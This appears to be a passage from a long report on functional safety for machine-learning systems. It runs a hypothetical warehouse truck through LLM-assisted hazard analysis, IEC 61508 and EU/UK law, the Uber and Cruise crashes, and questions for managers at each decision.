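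Some errors overstated the risk. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car slowing from 40 kilometres per hour. The engineers judged that the driver could probably avoid a collision and assigned ASIL B, but a model considered the situation nearly uncontrollable and assigned ASIL D. That mistake would cost money without endangering anyone. The model also described a rear-end collision without mentioning that the road ran downhill, which affects whether the driver can stop.

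Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are better suited to exploring hazards and drafting documents than to rating risk on their own. Even their support for the first two uses needs some caution, because the best score for matching the engineers' account of how the fault leads to an accident was 0.2 out of 1. Another language model assigned those scores, but they agreed closely with engineers' ratings in a sample of 180.

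The engineers are not a perfect standard either. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the entries, but they were checking existing answers, and agreement is easier that way than when each writes their own. The study also covers only one kind of malfunction, but it is still strong evidence against letting a model decide which hazards to ignore.

The truck's developers could use a model more safely by finishing their own list of hazards first and then asking it for additions. If it suggests 25 and only one is new and real, they have spent an hour or two and found a hazard they had missed. They can use the model's suggestions to add hazards or make ratings stricter, but they should require an engineer to justify every removed hazard or lowered rating from the evidence.

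Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, treat the AI tool as a system with hazards of its own. The tool may cite a safety standard that does not exist, or write a requirement too vague to test. In their design, conventional code lists every command in the system, along with four ways each could be unsafe. For example, the truck's brake command might fail to come, come when it should not, come at the wrong time or end too soon. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip one, but an engineer still has to judge whether each entry is right.

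### When the model changes overnight

Suppose a cloud-based assistant reviewed the brake controller in March and reported no faults. In September, a truck fails to stop, an investigator repeats the review, and the assistant reports a fault. If the supplier has updated the model since March, the investigator cannot tell whether the old version would always have missed the fault or only missed it by chance.

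Code written by an AI model is easier to preserve than a review by one. The developers can store the code and compile it again years later without the model. But if the model has changed and they ask it to revise the code, it may also rewrite parts that had already passed their tests. Any evidence they collected to qualify the tool also applies only to the old version of the model.

EN 50716 already requires developers to justify each new version of a T3 tool, and of a T2 tool if the function has a SIL. They may reuse earlier evidence if they can show that the new version is unlikely to contain significant unknown faults, for example from a credible list of the changes. They cannot show this if the supplier updates its model without notice or explanation.

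The 2026 draft amendment to *Railway Applications* advises developers who use cloud-based tools to consider how they will reproduce results in the long term, for example by keeping local copies. They should also record the versions of any models, data sets and outside services that change, which may mean working with the supplier or building their own tracking system. A model that the company runs on its own computers makes this much simpler, though it may be less capable than the best cloud models.

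Tetteh and colleagues' tool records the model, its settings and a fingerprint of each request and answer, but by default it does not keep the text. An investigator cannot recover the text from its fingerprint, so the truck's developers should also keep the full text. Tetteh and colleagues had reason to value such records, because one of their early results disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed settings.

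### The draft railway amendment

The amendment adds no technical requirements. It notes that AI can appear in tools of any class. It also clarifies that the standard's table of software architecture techniques, which includes an entry on AI, does not directly apply to support tools or the production of source code. A developer therefore could not cite that entry as a ban on coding assistants or as permission to skip the rules on tools. IEC's draft of the third edition of IEC 61508-3 similarly covers software used to develop a safety-related system and keeps specific requirements for support tools.

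According to a summary published with the railway draft, its guidance on AI tools covers output checking, independence of roles and competence, among other subjects. The binding rules on all three remain those in *Railway Applications*. The consultation on the draft closed on 26 June 2026, and no revised text appears to have followed. The catalogue gives April 2027 as the publication date, so the wording could still change.

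Existing independence rules bar the person who designs or writes a component for a function with a SIL from testing that component. One purpose is to make people in different roles less likely to share a misconception. If the programmer and the tester consult the same language model, they comply with the rule but may both pick up the same misconception from the model. The project records should therefore show which model each of them used, and for what.

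The supplier must keep evidence of each person's technical knowledge, qualifications, experience and training. For people who check AI-written work, a direct test would be more informative than a training certificate. The truck's developers could plant 20 realistic faults in AI-written code and ask a reviewer to find them without the assistant's help. If the reviewer finds 12, the developers should assume that about two in five of the real faults in AI-written code will also get past that reviewer.

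## What are senior managers answerable for?

If the reviewer of the truck's AI-written code finds only 12 of 20 planted faults, somebody has to decide whether to find a better reviewer or delay the release. IEC 61508 makes the company's managers responsible for decisions like this. The law adds further duties whether or not the company follows the standard, and individual managers can be prosecuted over breaches of some of them.

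### Management duties in IEC 61508

Part 1 of the 2010 edition requires every organisation responsible for a safety-related system, or for any phase of its lifecycle, to appoint one or more people with overall responsibility for that system or phase. They coordinate the safety work, including work that passes between companies. For the truck, one company might supply the camera, another might train the detector, and the warehouse might maintain the brakes. Unless somebody answers for the whole stopping function, each company could assume another had checked how the parts work together.

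Managers must also identify everyone else who does safety work and tell them what they are responsible for. The company has to assess and record each person's competence for the particular job, taking account of the SIL, the consequences of a failure and how new the design is. An engineer may be competent to approve the brake controller but not the training images.

The standard calls for managers to plan this work and follow up on its findings. If the hazard analysis recommends railings on the raised platforms, someone has to pursue the recommendation until the company resolves it. Managers also need a procedure for checking whether the truck is used as the developers assumed. The miss-rate limit is based on one person an hour being in the truck's path, so if the real number is five, the company should learn this from its records before there is an accident.

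A functional safety audit checks whether people are following the planned procedures and whether those procedures are suitable. In a functional safety assessment, independent assessors judge whether the system is safe enough. A company could pass every audit and still fail the assessment because the plan it followed never mentioned crouching people.

The assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. A qualified acceptance might limit the truck to 1 metre per second until the developers have collected data on more encounters. Managers then have to enforce that limit, even when the warehouse is behind with its orders.

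The third edition will tighten the rules on competence and independence. IEC describes its new annex on independence as covering "functional safety assurance activities", which suggests that the annex applies to more than the final assessment, perhaps including audits. Another change requires the hazard analysis to consider human factors, which would affect any company that relies on a supervisor to stop the truck.

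### European machinery law

Three European laws matter most to companies that make products like the truck.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses, such as safety components in electricity or water supply |
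| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices, and the latest date for new AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will cover the warehouse truck. The manufacturer must assess the risks, show that the truck meets the essential safety requirements and sign a declaration of conformity. It must keep the technical documentation for at least 10 years. If the manufacturer later has reason to believe the truck does not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the truck, and warn the national authorities if people are at risk. Member states set the penalties, which may include criminal penalties for serious infringements.

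The warehouse could also become a manufacturer. Suppose it raises the truck's speed to 3 metres per second, which the maker never planned, and must connect another scanner to the stopping function to make this safe. That is probably a "substantial modification", and whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected parts.

If the truck's detector has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and performs a safety function, the manufacturer cannot approve it alone. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work, must assess it, as a European Parliament summary confirms.

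Whether the truck's detector counts as evolving affects who has to assess the product. Its makers might argue that it does not evolve, because it stops learning before release. In the broader view of the testing company Intertek, a model with fixed parameters may still count if it learned in training to respond flexibly to new inputs, as almost any useful detector does.

| | If the detector counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
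|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a safety component | A notified body must assess it | The maker may declare conformity itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement |
| Built into the truck by the truck's maker | A notified body must assess the detector system, but not the rest of the truck | The maker can probably assess the whole truck itself |

The top right cell is based on draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission. In practice it helps suppliers little, because they would need harmonised standards (those the EU has formally recognised for this purpose) that deal adequately with trained detectors.

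The Commission's official guide may settle the meaning of the term, but the consultancy IBF Solutions reports that only draft chapters are available. Industry associations have asked for independent assessment of AI systems to start at least 24 months after the guide settles that meaning. The European Trade Union Confederation opposes any delay. Industry's complaint is reasonable, because companies cannot easily plan for a category nobody has clearly defined. But a delay would leave makers to judge their own detectors during the years when they have the least experience with them. A manager who plans to sell the truck in Europe should assume that the truck needs assessment by a notified body and contact one early.

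The regulation also sets requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour. They must stay within their defined task and space, people must be able to correct them at all times, and they must be able to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. All machinery must be able to keep a log of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. If version 4 of the detector misses somebody, an investigator should therefore be able to find out which trucks were running it.

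### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

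The same regulation takes machinery out of the AI Act's main system, so the truck's makers will not have to satisfy two sets of rules for one detector. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French body that follows European rules on workplace safety, describes this as a choice to prioritise sector-specific rules.

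The change reduces paperwork but does not exempt the truck. The Machinery Regulation's existing requirements apply from January 2027, and the added requirements will follow before anyone has much experience with the existing ones. The truck's makers would be wise to start collecting the records the AI Act describes now, because they cannot work out in 2028 who labelled an image in 2026.

Medical devices and other products that remain under the AI Act have a grace period. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it may keep selling the same type and model until it makes a significant change to the design. The maker of software that detects strokes in brain scans could therefore avoid the new duties by never improving it. The company should decide before the deadline whether its planned retraining would count as a significant change.

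### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Even proving that a trained model is defective could be very difficult. The directive therefore lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. So a company that cannot explain why its detector missed a crouching worker may be in a worse position than one with good records.

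Liability can also continue after the sale. A maker that controls the truck's software updates can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update the truck needs to stay safe. The directive makes companies liable, not their managers personally.

### The duty in Great Britain

Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect their employees, and other people affected by their work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act places a similar duty on companies that design, make or supply equipment for use at work. The warehouse and the truck's maker would both have duties, and neither could transfer its duties to the other by contract.

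In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that a company may decline a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose railings on the warehouse's platforms would cost £30,000 and prevent harm valued at £20,000. They would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company would probably have to install them, because £30,000 is not grossly disproportionate to £20,000. If they cost £2 million, the company could refuse, but the law sets no exact ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

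The duty continues after the truck reaches its SIL. A truck that meets its limit of one missed person in a million would still need another precaution if that precaution were cheap and effective. In a prosecution, the company has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so its records of rejected options may matter as much as its test results.

Section 37 lets prosecutors charge a director or manager as well as the company if the company commits an offence with that person's consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Courts have generally taken "manager" in provisions like this to mean someone with real authority over company policy.

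The IET says British authorities expect companies to demonstrate safety, usually by following established standards. If there is no suitable standard, a company can argue from first principles, but the IET recommends caution if the consequences could be severe. It adds that following its own guidance on AI may not be enough to comply with the law.

### The UN rules on automated driving

Vehicle regulators have gone further and made the company's management part of the approval. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They include UN Regulation No. 185, which can be used by countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles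 and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), but not warehouse trucks.

The adopted regulation will probably take effect in early 2027, because new UN regulations normally take effect about six months after the UN notifies the participating countries. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, needs national legislation. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, Canada would have to put the framework into its own regulations.

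Manufacturers need a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, and UN News (2026) reports that it must be audited. The system sets out who is responsible for safety, how the company finds and controls hazards, and how it responds to incidents. Manufacturers must also show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the vehicle may not rely on software that modifies itself while driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said at a meeting in March that the rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks.

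This approach suits machine learning because no fixed set of tests could cover everything a driverless car will meet. But auditors may approve well-written procedures that nobody follows. They can reduce that risk by choosing a few real incidents and tracing what the company did about each one.

### Why following a standard does not settle liability

If a company fully applies a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Authorities can challenge this presumption, and it does not extend to other requirements. For example, a standard for scanners would create no presumption that the truck's makers had adequate training data for their camera detector.

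An assessor checks a version of the truck against a document, but after an accident, a court may ask what the company knew by then and what it did. Suppose the truck passed its assessment in March, staff reported six late stops in May, managers ignored the reports, and a truck hit someone in June. The March certificate would not explain why the managers ignored those reports.

Under European product liability law, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury in question. The court takes compliance into account, but may still find a product defective even if it met every requirement.

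Conforming to standards offers no immunity, but it is worth paying for because it prevents some accidents and provides good evidence that the company took care. A company that departs from a well-known standard would have to explain why its own method was at least as good, which is difficult to argue after a death.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The official investigation report is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The later entries in the table also draw on *Blind Spot*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

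| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and began to track her |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Repeatedly changed her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around her as if she were stationary |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle on a collision course, but held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |

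The system detected her early enough to stop the car, which was travelling at 45 mph and was more than 100 metres away. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 29 metres. But the software never identified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would move into the car's path.

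The one-second delay was a precaution against false alarms. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limits, and its design did not allow emergency braking just to reduce the force of a collision. Even one second of hard braking would have slowed it by about 16 mph. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber's self-driving division had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.

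Managers had removed safeguards without replacing them. The company switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Less than five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one, Fortune (2019) reported. A second operator might have noticed that the first was looking down, and anyone properly assessing the risk should have asked what would replace that check. The division also had no formal safety plan and no separate safety department.

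Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber also made Volvo's safeguards available again while its own system was driving. The NTSB recommended that the company finish setting up a safety management system.

The NTSB does not assign legal liability, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and none of the managers whose decisions the NTSB criticised were convicted. Prosecutors did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

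### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the two companies' boards and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

The Cruise car braked, hit the woman and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove off and dragged her about 6 metres at up to roughly 7 mph. A side camera still showed her legs, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. The car finally stopped only when it detected an apparent wheel fault. She survived with serious injuries.

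The developers designed the pull-over to reduce risk, and it probably would have done so after a minor scrape. It was dangerous here because it relied on the same faulty perception of the scene as the rest of the system. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after a similar collision.

The findings about management concern what happened after the crash. By the time Cruise met regulators the next day, more than 100 of its employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Managers planned to rely on a video of the crash to inform the regulators. They played it without mentioning the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have stopped some officials from seeing that part. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to the press and its first written reports to the federal road safety regulator.

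Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. The companies' boards commissioned the firm's report, so its conclusion about intent deserves some caution, but its criticism of the leadership is severe.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operations across the country. The chief executive resigned in November, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. Both federal penalties were for what Cruise told the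 government about the crash, not for how its car responded. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

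## Why is guidance for managers thin, and what should they ask?

Uber's managers decided to take the second operator out of the car, and Cruise's managers decided how to brief regulators. Managers facing similar decisions about a trained model may find little advice. In a post introducing a flyer on AI and functional safety, the IET says that safety-related guidance for senior managers is "quite limited".

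The post cites no survey or count to support this. In *Safe use of AI on the edge*, a 2024 article for the IET, Lenton claims more narrowly that companies have plenty of advice on using AI to raise productivity, but managers responsible for safety-related systems can struggle to find authoritative advice. Both statements come from the organisation that offers the remedy, so they are worth comparing with what others have published.

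### The IET's flyer and its longer guide

The IET's *Artificial intelligence and functional safety* (2022) is a short flyer that divides the subject into ten "pillars", with a paragraph on each. The paragraph on algorithmic behaviour lists questions for deciding whether AI can deliver the required integrity level, such as whether the model's output can be explained. If the truck's developers answered yes and showed their manager a heat map, nothing in the flyer would help the manager decide whether that answer was good enough.

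The IET's 2024 guide covers the same topics in about 50 pages and is free to download. Volunteers from industry and government wrote it with support from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of Britain's Ministry of Defence. The guide still has ten pillars, but the IET renamed some and put them in a different order.

| Pillar in 2024 | Pillar in 2022, with its position | Main concern |
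|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazard analysis and risk assessment | Dynamic hazards and safety arguments (8) | How the model's errors could hurt someone |
| 2. Specification and architecture | Specification (10) | What the system must do, and which part does it |
| 3. Data | Data (1) | Whether the data are independent, reliable and varied enough |
| 4. Machine learning | Learning (3) | How the model learns, and whether it continues to learn in use |
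| 5. Verification, validation and assurance | Verification and validation (4) | What the tests can show |
| 6. Security | Security (5) | Who could tamper with the system |
| 7. Algorithmic behaviour | Algorithmic behaviours (6) | Whether anyone can explain and predict the outputs |
| 8. Human factors in AI safety | Human factors (7) | What people can realistically do |
| 9. Maintenance and operation | Maintenance and operation (9) | How the system stays safe in use |
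| 10. Legal and ethical considerations | Legal and ethical considerations (2) | What the company owes to others |

The new order is better for a manager. The 2022 list began with data and ended with the specification, which is roughly the order a project follows when it goes wrong because the team started from the images it already had. The 2024 list begins with hazards, and a diagram matches the pillars to the phases of the IEC 61508 lifecycle.

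The IET also became less dismissive of older methods. The flyer calls traditional top-down and bottom-up hazard analysis problematic for AI and recommends techniques that study the behaviour of the whole system. The later guide keeps traditional techniques, such as fault trees, and suggests adding the newer ones. A company can therefore extend its existing process instead of replacing it.

In the flyer's diagram, the foundations of AI safety included the question of how AI can affect safety culture. The 2024 diagram replaced this with functional safety standards and the specifics of the application. That was a loss for managers, because they influence culture more than engineers do, and the NTSB traced Uber's failings in Tempe to safety culture.

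The guide's intended audience is also unclear. The IET web page offers it to "non-specialist senior managers", but the introduction addresses organisations and practitioners working in AI and functional safety. The text suits practitioners better. For example, the IET advises "sufficient independence" between training and test data. An engineer can act on that, but a manager who asks about it also needs to know which answer should delay a release. Alec Banks, a Dstl scientist who contributed to the guide, told Lenton that the group did not intend to write a formal rule book.

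### Why so little exists

The best-supported explanation for the thin guidance is that experts have not agreed on what managers should be told. In 2024 the IET wrote that there was no generally agreed body of knowledge about what process is sufficient to assure the safety of AI. A 2026 report by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, still describes the maturity of AI technology as relatively low. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) write that gaps in assurance must close before autonomous AI systems reach integrity comparable to that of conventional ones.

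In April 2026, a member of the British Parliament asked the government to assess the merits of a national safety standard for AI that recognises people near mobile plant and heavy machinery. The standard would set a minimum accuracy and reduce false alerts. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who replied, neither supported nor rejected the idea. He pointed to a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which will support research into assurance techniques. The truck's makers therefore still have no official minimum accuracy to meet.

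Disagreement among experts cannot fully explain why guidance for managers is thin, because much of what a manager needs is not in dispute. For example, experts can advise a director to ask who counted the encounters even if they disagree about how to verify a neural network.

Unfinished standards are another likely cause. TS 22440, which the IET expected in 2026, and the third edition of IEC 61508 are both still drafts. Authors are probably reluctant to summarise rules that may change, but none of these sources confirms this. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. It says that benchmarks for using AI are still developing, but does not give this as the reason for the timing.

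There is direct evidence that authors write mainly for engineers. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, says its guidance on autonomous systems is for "informed developers". *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, 2026) discusses autonomous factory vehicles, which are similar to the truck, and proposes a single safety case that combines ethics, system safety and AI assurance. Its list of intended readers includes practitioners, policymakers, researchers and technology developers, but not company directors.

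Price is a much weaker explanation. The 61508 Association directs readers to BSI to buy the current edition of IEC 61508, and a curious manager may not bother to buy it, but a company that can afford a fleet of trucks can afford the standard. Some of the most detailed engineering guidance is free, including *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York. If managers don't read it, its length and vocabulary are likelier reasons than price.

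The shortage of published safety cases probably also makes guidance for managers harder to write. The SMIRK paper documents that partners feared liability, which shows reluctance to publish in at least one project, but it is an inference that more published cases would have led to better advice for directors. Accident reports partly fill the gap, but they describe decisions that went wrong, and managers also need examples of someone rightly delaying a product.

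### General advice on AI governance

Directors have plenty of general advice on AI, which may make the gap harder to notice. The Institute of Directors' *AI Governance in the Boardroom* (2025) has chapters on board accountability, impact assessments, data sources and an independent review committee. These would suit a bank choosing a chatbot as well as a truck manufacturer. None of those headings refers to how reliably a safety function must work. The Institute of Directors describes AI governance as highly dependent on context, so it would be unfair to criticise the paper for leaving out integrity levels. But a board could complete a general checklist and wrongly believe it has dealt with safety.

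Advice on human oversight shows how this could happen. WilmerHale's *AI and Directors' Duties* (2026), a law firm's note for boards of British companies, recommends clear rules on when a person must review an AI system's output, and training in how the system can fail. *A Director's Guide to AI Governance*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, also emphasises human oversight. This is good advice for a system that screens job applications, where the reviewer can take an hour, but the truck's supervisor has only one second. A board that appointed a supervisor and did nothing more would have followed the advice without reducing the risk to people in the aisle.

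### Does the IET's claim still hold?

Some guidance for leaders existed before the flyer. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), one of the laboratory's "biscuit books", explains in plain language why an organisation needs confidence in algorithms and in the systems built around them. More guidance has appeared since, and defence ministries have gone furthest in assigning duties to senior people.

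The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive for the ministry's own organisations, which each nominate Responsible AI Senior Officers to be accountable for ethics and compliance. Whittaker reports in *AI and Defence* that a newer handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre adds a map of recommended activities, the evidence each one needs, and the route for escalating a problem from the development team to senior officers. Suppliers do not have to appoint such an officer, though many have someone in a similar role. The truck's makers could similarly name one person to whom an engineer can take an unresolved doubt.

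Other publications for leaders are less specific. Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026), in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, explain to military commanders how AI works, where it helps and what risks it brings, but they focus on using AI wisely rather than building it. *Leading the Human-AI Revolution* (Johnson and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest exception to the IET's claim. This 66-page guide for technology leaders covers safety-critical systems that combine software with physical equipment. It includes a model for deciding when an AI system should act by itself and when a person must intervene, with case studies of autonomous vehicles, drones, medical wearables and factory robots.

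Two surveys of practitioners provide only indirect evidence about whether directors have enough guidance, because neither was designed to find out. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes an HSE study of about 250 cases of AI in development or use, some of which involved control of autonomous vehicles. According to Burges Salmon's *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors*, respondents reported difficulties including lack of training, poor awareness of inaccurate results, and problems with data. They also reported conventional precautions, such as fail-safe controls on vehicles and zones that people may not enter. HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals to take part in another survey, about how they use AI tools when making decisions.

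The claim that guidance for managers is thin was probably fair in 2022, and a narrower version of it still is. A director can now find advice on governing AI and some advice on leading safety-critical projects. But it is still hard to find guidance that explains, for a particular safety function, what evidence a director should demand and which answers should lead them to stop the product.

### Questions for four decisions

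A company makes four main decisions about a product like the truck: whether the idea is sound, whether to fund it, whether to release it, and whether to accept each later change. No standard prescribes the questions below. They cover the whole product before the model, the order Adelard recommends for hazard analysis.

| Decision | Question | Evidence to demand | Answer that should stop the project | Who must be independent |
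|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Can we do this without machine learning? | A hazard analysis that leaves the model out, and costed conventional alternatives | "Nobody has costed them" | A safety engineer whose job does not depend on the AI project |
| Concept | What happens when the model is wrong? | A usage level and technology class, with reasons for both | "It is class III, and it can affect a safety function" | The assessor who reviews the classification |
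| Funding | How often may the product miss someone? | A limit per encounter, and a count of encounters at a real site | "It is 99% accurate" | The people who count the encounters |
| Funding | Can we afford to prove it after every retraining? | A test plan with numbers, dates and costs | "The budget covers the first release" | A statistician outside the development team |
| Release | Whom does it miss most often? | Results for each group and condition, with people and sites that were not in the training data | "We haven't checked", or any group over its limit | Testers who took no part in training the model |
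| Release | What protects those people? | Tests of the second safeguard on cases the first one missed | "We multiplied the two miss rates", or "the supervisor will stop it" without timed trials | The second safeguard, and the people who test it |
| Release | What does the assessor still doubt? | The full assessment report, with its conditions | "They couldn't see the data" | The assessor, to at least the level IEC 61508 sets |
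| Change | What is different, in the model or around it? | An impact analysis, and a comparison of old and new versions on each encounter | "The supplier can't tell us which version we have" | A reviewer who did not make the change |
| Change | Who can restrict the product tonight? | A named person, alarm thresholds and a rehearsed procedure | "We would have to ask the sales director" | The named person, who must not answer for delivery targets |

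A stop need not be permanent. If the project stopped because nobody had costed the alternatives, it can resume once somebody has. The manager should write down the conditions for restarting, because a team under pressure may otherwise return a week later with the same answer, presented more persuasively.

### Applying the questions to the truck

The concept decision may remove the need for a detector. Suppose the warehouse moves its walkways and fences off the aisles, so that each truck meets only maintenance staff, about once every 1,000 hours instead of once an hour. It also puts railings on the raised platforms, and the laser scanner then misses one person in 10,000. Without a trained model, the truck would fail to detect someone once in 10 million hours, a tenth of the rate its limit allows.

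This alternative needs evidence too. Maintenance staff may lie on the floor below the scanner's beam, so the scanner could miss them more often. People may also prop the gates open. If the gates were open for one hour in every 100, and the trucks met people at the old rate during that hour, the failure rate would rise to about 1.1 per million hours, just over the limit. An interlock that stops the trucks when a gate is open would deal with this, and engineers have decades of experience with interlocks.

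The IET gives two reasons to take this option seriously. A relatively simple safety-related system is likely to be easier to justify, and it is questionable whether anyone could trust AI enough to replace conventional safety-related systems with it. Supporters of the detector could fairly reply that a fence is useless if staff have to collect goods from the same aisles all day. In that case, the company could use the detector only to slow the truck early, or rely on it to protect people the scanner misses.

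If it chooses to rely on the detector, the funding decision depends heavily on the cost of repeated tests. Without railings, the developers need about 3,000 staged encounters with people the scanner misses. A crew that stages 30 a day would take 100 working days. If the developers retrain the detector three times a year, the crew would need 300 days, more than most people work in a year. With railings, the developers need only about 300 encounters, which take ten days for each version. If the crew costs £1,000 a day, railings that cost £30,000 would save £270,000 a year in testing. A manager who saw only the budget for the first release would have no reason to look for this saving.

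Suppose the camera missed one person in those 300 encounters, and the manager must decide whether to release it while customers are waiting. The developers cannot yet claim with 95% confidence that the camera meets the limit of one miss in 100. One miss in 300 is well below that limit, but a single miss raises the number of encounters they need to about 470. The manager should also ask whom the camera missed. If it was the only wheelchair user in the trial, the other 299 encounters don't show that the camera can detect wheelchair users.

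Later changes may not look like safety decisions. For example, the warehouse manager might ask before Christmas to raise the truck's top speed from 2 to 2.5 metres per second. The model would stay the same, and the request might never reach the developers. But at the higher speed the truck needs about 4.4 metres to stop, so the detector would get only two images, instead of ten, of someone 5 metres ahead before the truck has to brake. Somebody other than the warehouse manager should decide, because the manager has to get the orders out by Christmas.
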